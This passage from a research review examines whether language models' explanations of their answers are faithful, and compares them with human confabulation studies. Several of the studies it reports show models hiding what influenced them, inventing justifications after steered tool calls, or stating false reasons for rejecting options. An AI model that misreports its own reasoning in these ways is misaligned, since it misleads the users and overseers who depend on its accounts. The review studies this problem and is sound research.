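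2. For each attribute, a model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. If the attribute makes no difference, the decisions that change should go in each direction about equally often.
4. Another model reads the reasoning behind the decisions that changed. If more than 30% of it cites the attribute as a reason, the search drops the attribute, because the influence is not hidden.

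The search covered seven models making hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The search also found influences that earlier studies had not tested. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave a 4.8-point advantage to loan applicants who seemed proficient in English and a 4.4-point advantage to those who wrote formally.

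To test the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B biases they had chosen. The method detected 85% of the biases they told the model to keep out of its reasoning, and correctly flagged none that the model stated openly. Rewriting an application can change more than the intended attribute, and the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason.

Each of these effects is an influence that the stated reasons leave out, so it matters when someone asks for an account of what drove an answer. Even the search can't show what drove the answer for a particular applicant, because the 3.7-point difference is an average over 2,500 applications.

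The search also drops an attribute if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentions demographic details far more than the other models, called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting" in some loan decisions. If such a detail did sway a decision, the denial would be false and more misleading than silence, but the search would miss it.

### Labels and the reasons that judges give

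Developers often use language models to judge other models' work. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked models to compare two summaries of the same document and explain their preference. A language model had written one summary, and older software had assembled the other from sentences in the document. The researchers varied only the labels. The judges saw no labels, correct source labels, swapped source labels, or a badge that looked credible but carried no information. In another condition, they saw swapped labels first and were then shown the correct ones.

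Tapwal and colleagues found that judges' decisions and explanations shifted substantially with the labels. If swapping a label changes the verdict but the judge cites only the summary's accuracy or fluency, the explanation omits an influence. They also measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. If a judge gives different reasons for the same verdict under different labels, some of those reasons probably didn't help cause it, although each set might have been enough by itself. These findings cast more doubt on the explanation as an account of what caused the verdict than as support for it, because anyone with the document can check whether a summary is accurate.

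### Changing the stated reason

The most direct way to test whether a reason helped cause an answer is to remove the reason and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using questions about films and people. Each question came with several possible answers and a short profile of each. After choosing, the model named an answer it had rejected and said what that answer's profile lacked.

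In one example, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out the 1921 film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence mentioning the death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change the model's original choice. The stated reason therefore seems to have influenced the choice in this case.

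The overall results are less clear. With three small models and four options per question, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. When only one of the two edits changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often. But the difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with the original three when they had six options. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one it had not mentioned, even though the sentence did not address the model's complaint.

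A choice that stays the same does not prove that the stated reason had no effect, because the option may have other defects. Rastogi's clearest finding is that in about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact that the model said was missing. These complaints are false, so they don't support the model's choice, and anyone can see this by reading the profile.

A model's written steps may also not be what produced its answer, even when the answer is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes cases in which a model made a mistake in an intermediate step, never corrected it in writing, and still finished with the right answer. A reader who followed the steps literally would get a different result, so the faulty step did not determine the answer, and the model left out whatever computation corrected the mistake. The written steps therefore don't support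 the answer, and they explain little about how the model reached it.

### Decisions read before the reasoning begins

If a model decides before it starts to reason, the reasons it then writes can't be what led to the decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in models that can call tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. For each of the four combinations, they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the model's internal states whether it would call a tool. All four probes scored above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

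The probe could predict a tool call before the model has decided to make one, just by picking up on the request. If a user asks about the weather and a weather tool is available, for example, a call is likely. The researchers therefore tried to change the decision. They isolated a pattern, much as Lindsey did with concepts, by taking the average difference between the model's states before a tool call and its states when no call followed. They then added this pattern to the model's states or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of the change. A pattern taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

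One user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without intervention, the model replied that it could not play music. When the researchers pushed it towards a tool call, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume but that the user might want the song anyway, and it set the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the reasoning before and after such changes. For one test set, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the researchers' interference had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call. In the other five, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. These reasons are false, and they don't support the call because the tool was the wrong one or the details were made up. They also omit the interference, though it would be harsh to blame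 a model for not reporting something so unusual.

Esakkiraja and colleagues read the results as evidence that models can decide first and rationalise afterwards. But they kept applying the change while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the model had decided before reasoning. Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B more susceptible to the change. On one test set, the strongest setting produced unwanted tool calls in 62% of cases when the model reasoned first and 29% when it answered directly. Reasoning should not have made that difference if it had no causal role. The invented reasons may well have helped cause the unwanted calls, in which case they belong in a true account of why the model made them, even though they were terrible justifications for doing so.

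Later work supports the idea that models internally represent the decision whether to call a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds a similar pattern that carries over between tools and subjects. It also finds that the instructions surrounding a request make the model lean towards a call by default, and that the content of the request can suppress this leaning.

Some decisions form later. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. For most of the reasoning, a probe of the model's internal states predicted the decision little better than the text alone did. The probe's score then rose sharply near the end, to 0.976 on the same scale. When the model had to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 from the start. When it reasoned first in this task, the model seems to have reached its decision through that reasoning, so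 its written reasons could have been its grounds.

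## Evidence that stated reasons carry information about the answer

An experiment that checks whether an explanation omits a planted hint can't show how much of the rest of the explanation is right. A model may cite a patient's chest pain, leave out a hint from the user, and still have relied partly on the chest pain. Researchers measure what an explanation conveys by testing whether it helps a reader predict the model's other answers.

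### The prediction test

Someone who knows why a model gave an answer should be better at predicting its answers to similar questions. In case B, the model's explanation suggests that Hughes would rank first if he had fifteen years in the trade and Bennett had one, which may well be true. It also suggests that the eight-year résumé would still rank first if the names were swapped, which is false. Since the explanation helps with the first prediction but misleads on the second, a fair test has to include both kinds.

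Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families:

1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data, which differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
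3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the answer to the second case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the second question, and the researchers score both predictions.

The gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

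normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, predictors were right 70.37% of the time without the explanations and 81.19% of the time with them. They gained 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, which is a normalised gain of 36.5%. For the even smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, the predictors' accuracy rose from 65.73% to 69.51%, a normalised gain of 11.0%. These were the highest and lowest normalised gains among the 18 models. A normalised gain of zero would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative one that they made the predictions worse.

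Every model's explanations therefore helped on average, though even the best left almost two-thirds of the errors in place. The benefit also varied widely by subject. Across all the models, the normalised gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about road accidents. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so a reader would have done better without its explanations.

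About 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five of the predictors that Mayne and colleagues used. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. As in case B, the stated reason favoured the same choice both times.

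When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the second person had a different education or occupation, but not if that person differed in race, sex or age. The misleading explanations did not generally come from concealed social bias. The researchers suggest that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task.

Explanations also help less when the reader already predicts the model well. GPT-5 mini, one of the stronger predictors, was right 77.9% of the time without explanations and 83.2% with them, a normalised gain of about 24%. Qwen3-32B, the weakest, went from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. The main results cover only questions with two possible answers, and the researchers describe extending them to free text as an open problem.

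### Edits that should change the answer

The model can also propose the altered input. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify texts, for example to say whether a film review was positive or negative. They then asked each model to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and gave it the edited text to classify. A model's flip rate is the percentage of edited texts for which its answer changes.

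The study covered ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger models did much better. The flip rate had a 0.87 correlation with size and rose about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. That increase can't continue for long, since six doublings would add 72 points and a flip rate can't exceed 100%.

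A successful edit shows that a change is enough to alter the answer, but not that the model has identified what decided it. In case B, the model could propose deleting all of Bennett's experience. That might well reverse the ranking, but Hughes would learn nothing about the names from it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit minimal, and finds that the edits models naturally produce succeed only in a trivial sense. The models did not try to predict their own answer to the edited text unless prompted, and prompting them did not significantly improve their results.

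Kalyvas and colleagues found that their models' edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but even a small edit can greatly alter the meaning. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a film review changes only one word, yet it would change almost any reader's verdict.

They also found that a prompt can make explanations look better while making them less faithful. In one condition, the model had to identify the main reason for its answer and then edit that part of the text. Its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often.

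### Whether larger models explain themselves better

Other measures do not improve as steadily with size. In the prediction test, the normalised gain rose from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 35.6% for the largest, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.8%, the larger Sonnet 4.5 33.8%, and Opus 4.5, the largest, 28.4%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. The three earlier studies they cite reached different conclusions. Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness improves with size, Matton and colleagues found that it worsens, and Parcalabescu and Frank found mixed results.

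*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) measured how well a reader could tell from a model's reasoning whether a planted hint had changed its answer. Qwen3-235B scored 35%, the same as Qwen3-4B, which is almost sixty times smaller.

The disagreement is probably partly because the tests require different skills. To change its own answer with a small edit, a model has to write well and identify which words in a text matter, and larger models are better at both. Mentioning a hint takes little skill, so larger models have less of an advantage. The strong effect of model size on flip rates is therefore weak evidence that larger models give more faithful explanations when a user asks "Why?"

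### Whether a model has special knowledge of itself

A good explanation might help a predictor even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Without explanations, the predictors often expected the answer to change when it didn't. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2% when it had the explanation. Any convincing argument for the first answer might have produced some of this reduction by making that answer seem less likely to change.

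Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged self-knowledge, or information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

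If so, that knowledge accounts for little of the benefit. The substitute explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did. Models that have learned from similar text probably weigh the evidence about heart disease in similar ways, so one model's argument helps predict another's answers.

The idea of comparing a model with an outsider comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models to predict features of their own hypothetical output, such as its second character or whether it would favour short-term gains. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new sets of questions. GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time after training on the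 same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it.

This ability carried over to new subject matter but not to harder questions about themselves. The models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, and they did not improve consistently on broader tests of self-knowledge. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama was 74.5% accurate about itself, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate about Llama. Predicting such changes is closer to what Hughes wants to know about than predicting the second character of an output.

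*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for such advantages. Two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better because of those differences rather than because it can inspect itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that models explain their own internal workings better than other models can after the same training, but also that the more similar two models are, the better one can explain the other. A model's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come partly from similarity, since it is more similar to itself than to any other model.

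Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each of the two models, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The evidence for special self-knowledge is therefore mixed, and any effect on explanations of real decisions seems small. The explanations may still be accurate, because a model can be right about itself even when an outsider could have worked out the same thing.

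### Training models to report what influences them

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They assigned each of 100 characters a type of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height and floor area. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on examples of the resulting choices but never showed them the weights. Then they used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and separately asked the models to state those weights.

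The stated weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. In versions without the preference training, the correlation was close to zero, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The models stated their weights and made their choices in separate conversations, so they could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices.

A second round of training, on examples of correct reports, raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in that round. The gain carried over to preferences that the researchers had not instilled, where the correlation for new characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the gain carries over to processes other than weighing a set of features, and they leave open whether the models were introspecting.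 The prompts listed the features, so the models never had to identify an influence that nobody had asked about.

#### Rewarding explanations that help a reader predict

Hase and Potts trained models on a version of the prediction test. They added hints to questions and rewarded reasoning from which another model could tell whether the hint had changed the answer. When the reasoning didn't make this clear, the model rewrote it to state the hint's influence, and the researchers trained it on the new version. On one set of logic questions, the share of influential hints that a reader could detect from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

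In one example, a user asked whether eating their husband's last doughnut was wrong and suggested it wasn't. Before training, the model answered "no" and gave an argument that did not mention the user's opinion. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to fit the user's view, and still answered "no". This admission came before the answer, so it may have helped produce the answer. The training can therefore make a model's account of its process true partly by changing that process.

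The gains carried over to new hints and new sets of questions, but only if the hint favoured an option. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% when the hint was evidence against one. Training on ordinary variations of a question, with no hint, improved predictions by only about 2 points, and the researchers saw no transfer between hints and these variations.

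#### Detecting an influence and mentioning it

Cheah and colleagues inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to say whether the insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this but still didn't mention the insertion's influence when asked to explain the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded explanations that mentioned the insertion only if it had affected the answer. For users' opinions, this raised the correlation between influence and mention from close to zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen.

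The improvement held on new sets of questions, with correlations as high as 0.691, but barely carried over to a different kind of insertion. After training on random words, Llama reached 0.178 on users' opinions. Training on users' opinions had no similar effect on random words, and training Qwen on random words had no similar effect on users' opinions. A company that trained its model this way to disclose the influence of a user's opinion could not assume that the model would also disclose the influence of an applicant's name.

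The researchers also note that they worked out which insertions mattered before training, but training can change a model's answers. The final scores may therefore partly reflect answers that drifted towards the old labels rather than more faithful explanations.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether old labels cause this kind of problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour, and its behaviour changed somewhat during training even though they penalised changes. When the correct explanation of the new behaviour differed from the old one, the model gave the new explanation in 79% of cases involving hints, 82% involving moral judgements and 63% involving refusals, although it had never seen labels for its new behaviour. The explanations also continued to match the model's behaviour when the researchers deliberately trained new behaviour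 at the same time.

This suggests that training can still work with old labels, as long as the model's behaviour stays fairly stable. Without the penalty, the model's explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. The main tests used new questions from the same tasks, so they don't show that the skill extends to other kinds of influence.

#### Learning from unplanned behaviour

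Karvonen and colleagues used a much wider range of influences. They had a language model search other models' replies to real users for unexpected behaviour and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 replies from Gemma 3 27B explaining a piece of code misstated the range of numbers a function could return. When the investigating model renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", 1 of 30 replies contained the mistake. The original names had apparently misled Gemma about what the function did.

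The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. This training generalised further than the others. The models improved on planted hints, which they had not been trained on, and on conversations from a different source. After training, they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the transcript.

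Training on open-ended explanations gave worse results. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at attributing its answers to a hint rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This is a serious limitation, because "Why?" invites an open-ended explanation. It is easier to train a model to answer a specific question such as "Would you change the ranking if I swapped the names?", but only someone who already suspects that the names affected the ranking will ask it.

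### Objections to the measures

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the standard ways of measuring faithfulness don't suit language models. Many of these methods alter an input and compare the answers, assuming that a model that reasons the same way will answer the same way. But a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, and asking for an explanation can affect the answer. Models may also still classify a text's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses it, because they rely on what they learned in training. Artificial edits can trigger refusals or contain patterns that a model exploits to pass the test.

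Researchers can address the variation in outputs by running each prompt many times. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 replies to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it changed it by 15 points or less.

Mayne and colleagues instead estimated how much the variation could lower their scores. A predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations achieved 35.6% and 34.9%. Variation therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. Variation is also unlikely to explain the positive results, because the researchers score predictions with and without the explanation against the same answers.

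The prediction test also avoids some of the other problems. Its altered inputs come from real data, so they are less likely to look unnatural to a model. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Qwen3-32B, whose score stayed between 26.3% and 29.9% on the three datasets tested. But asking for an explanation could still change the answer. If it does, the test measures how well models explain the answers they give when asked for an explanation.

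The objection about removed words is weaker than it looks. If a model says it called a review negative because of the word "dreadful", but would have called it negative without that word, its explanation may well be wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this reading. The result is relevant but not conclusive, since the word could have been one of several sufficient grounds.

They recommend also judging explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so this would not settle the dispute over faithfulness. Anyone who follows their advice still needs a way to tell which explanations are faithful.

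### Predicting an answer and reporting its cause

A good score on the prediction test shows that explanations contain information about how a model will answer similar questions, but not that they report what caused the original answer. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants from certain postcodes but cites their low incomes. If people in those postcodes usually have low incomes, the explanation will predict most of the rejections. It will fail only for the few applicants who have high incomes and live in those postcodes, or have low incomes and live elsewhere.

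The choice of altered inputs therefore matters a great deal. Mayne and colleagues use real cases and let two features differ at once, because single artificial changes can be unrealistic and miss how features interact. But when two features change together, it is harder to tell which one mattered. Changing only the names, as the colleague does in case B, isolates their influence but doesn't test what else affected the decision.

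An explanation can predict behaviour well while misdescribing the process behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. It hadn't, but someone who had never learned to add could use its description to predict its answers to other sums. Conversely, information about a model's internal states may not help much in predicting its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools for reading those states, and none improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but one tool's output explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

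Guo and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model's explanations draw on the same processing as its answers. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied the model's internal states from one question to the other, at one point in the network at a time, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The points that most affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because the model has to read the question for both tasks, but the correlation was 0.527 for a model trained without the penalty on changes in behaviour. The difference suggests that the first model's explanations drew on much of the same processing as its answers. However, these explanations only stated whether removing a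 known hint would change the answer, which is far simpler than explaining why one candidate ranked above another.

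## How people's after-the-fact reasons compare

Psychologists showed decades ago that people also misreport why they made their choices. We still treat people as able to justify what they say, so unfaithful explanations seem to be no reason to treat models differently. Whether this parity argument works depends partly on how often people's stated reasons are wrong, and partly on whether people differ from models in some other relevant way.

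### Stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave a pair's position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

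In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. About half of those who gave a target answer would have given it without the cue, so such a reason may fully explain their answers.

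People also cite things that made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. So people make all three kinds of mistake found in models' explanations. They leave out an influence, cite something that had no effect and, in the case of the stockings, describe a quality difference that did not exist.

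Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. As evidence, they point out that people who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes about what had influenced the participants as the participants did. The fresh text argument is a similar claim about chatbots. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, though, a plausible reason will often be the true one, because the real cause of a choice is often obvious.

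### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% when the researchers included later reports. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

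Most people explained the swapped choice as if it were their own. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some explanations after a swap could only have been about the wrong face, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as a reason. Others reflected the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped picture looked solemn.

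Later experiments also found that few people report a swap immediately. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found a rate of 16.9% in a Singaporean sample. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found a rate of about 10% among adolescents, but more than half of them reported a swap afterwards. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found a similar difference, with 18.9% of swaps reported immediately and 60.9% reported at some point.

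This gap suggests that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 people in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They used a computer instead of a card trick and left the picture on screen for five seconds before asking for reasons. In their experiment with colour photographs, people reported 56% of swaps at once and 92% either then or afterwards. With faces, the figures were 60% and 72%. In both experiments, people's pupils widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they did not mention at the time. People who are told about the trick may then remember their original choice without having noticed the swap, but 30 of the 41 people who saw the photographs brought up the swaps before the researchers explained them.

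Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed the effect, and that participants had not merely been afraid to say something was odd. Still, social pressure seems to play some part. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025) that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

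The dispute is about whether people notice the swap, and both sides can accept that people give reasons for choices they did not make. Ten of the people who saw Grassi and colleagues' photographs never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen, and nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. If they did notice the swap, they knew themselves well enough but were not candid when they gave their reasons.

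Wu (2026) ran a version of this test on people and models in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot replies, and when Wu swapped their choices, they missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu also told fifteen language models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other reply. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models had an advantage because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the people could no longer see what they had chosen. When the models' first answers gave only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%, but six models still caught nearly every false statement.

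### When people do know their reasons

These experiments probably make people seem worse at explaining themselves than they are. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), argue that position was at best an indirect cause of the stocking choices. Shoppers usually examine items from left to right. If they prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last, they will end up with the right-most pair, but "quality" would still be a correct report of how they decided. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the stocking case concerns what caused the decision process, not the process itself.

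A recruiter in case B could use the same defence. Perhaps Bennett's name made long service seem important, and the recruiter then did rank the candidates by length of service. The stated reason would be an accurate report of the last step in the recruiter's reasoning, but Hughes still wouldn't learn what he wants to know, because the standard changed with the names.

A philosopher's commentary published with Newell and Shanks's review also objects that people had no good reason to prefer one of the identical stockings, so any merit they cited was bound to be wrong. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how well people report reasons they do have. Consistent with this, *People confabulate with high confidence* finds that people confidently make up reports about their decisions when they have little internal evidence to go on. Wu's models were also more likely to accept a false statement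 about their choice when their original preference was weak.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) examined choices that people did have reasons for. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that varied in nine respects, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then stated how much weight they had given to each respect, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. For homes, the average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. The average for films was 0.57. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

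Other participants saw all of one person's choices and were paid more the better they judged that person's weights. Their correlations were lower than the person's own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their choices that they could not have learned just by watching themselves choose. On a similar task, GPT-4o did about as well as people did with films, but models' advantage over outsiders, when researchers have found one, looks smaller than people's.

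Morris and colleagues' result has limits too. They told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and they listed the attributes, so participants did not have to notice unexpected influences such as the position of some stockings or the name on a résumé. Only 35% to 47% of participants correctly identified the method they had used to turn the weights into a choice. People therefore seem fairly good at reporting how they weighed the merits they considered, but poor at noticing influences they would not think of as reasons.

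### Reasons for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasons are mainly for social use, rather than for helping a lone thinker reach better conclusions. People give reasons to justify themselves and persuade others, and they assess other people's reasons to decide whom and what to believe. This would explain why people produce reasons so readily, often afterwards and whether or not those reasons guided them.

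The reasons people give may still affect what they do. In another commentary on Newell and Shanks, the psychologists Baumeister, Vohs and Masicampo propose that "conscious thinking is for talking", but they also cite extensive experimental evidence that conscious thoughts affect behaviour.

Mercier and Sperber's view supports the parity argument where listeners can assess the reason themselves, as in case A. But people also justify themselves to show what sort of person they are and what others can expect of them. A recruiter who cites length of service leads colleagues to expect that the next candidate with long service will do well too. Even if the reason sounded good, the colleagues' expectation will be wrong if the recruiter is actually responding to names.

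### The parity argument

Set out in full, the argument is as follows:

1. People sometimes give reasons that did not lead them to what they claim.
2. We still count them as having justified their claims if the reasons are good.
3. We should judge models by the same standard, unless some relevant difference calls for another.
4. There is no such difference.
5. So a model can justify a claim with good reasons that did not lead it to the claim.

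The experiments establish that people sometimes give reasons that did not lead them to their claims, which is enough for the argument. It is less clear that we knowingly accept such reasons. Listeners may count a claim as justified only because they presume that the reasons are the speaker's own, so it matters how they react when they learn otherwise. A colleague who learns that a mathematician announced a theorem before proving it will still accept the proof. But a manager who learns that a recruiter's rankings vary with the candidates' names will not accept eight years' experience as enough to justify a ranking, and will probably want someone else to rank the candidates again.

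How we treat people therefore supports the argument for claims like the one in case A. In case B, treating the model as we would treat a person means distrusting the ranking. Parity also leaves open whether the common standard should be lenient or strict, so someone who holds the own-grounds view can accept parity and conclude that we have been too lenient with people.

### The dispute over a double standard

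Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They think automated decisions should be justified the way people justify decisions to each other, by giving reasons and aims rather than describing the workings of a brain or a network.

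Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the double standard argument in two premises and rejects it. The premises are that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and that if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. One can accept the first premise and still doubt the second. If two doctors both write illegible prescriptions, each should still write more clearly, and a hospital that can easily get one of them to do so has no reason to wait for the other. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) defends a double standard, arguing that some kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

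This debate began with systems that gave no reasons, like the one that scored Lucie's credit. Language models give reasons in the form that Zerilli and colleagues ask for, but case B shows that the right form isn't enough. Morris and colleagues' results weaken the claim that people are just as opaque, at least for choices where they deliberately weigh merits.

### Proposed differences

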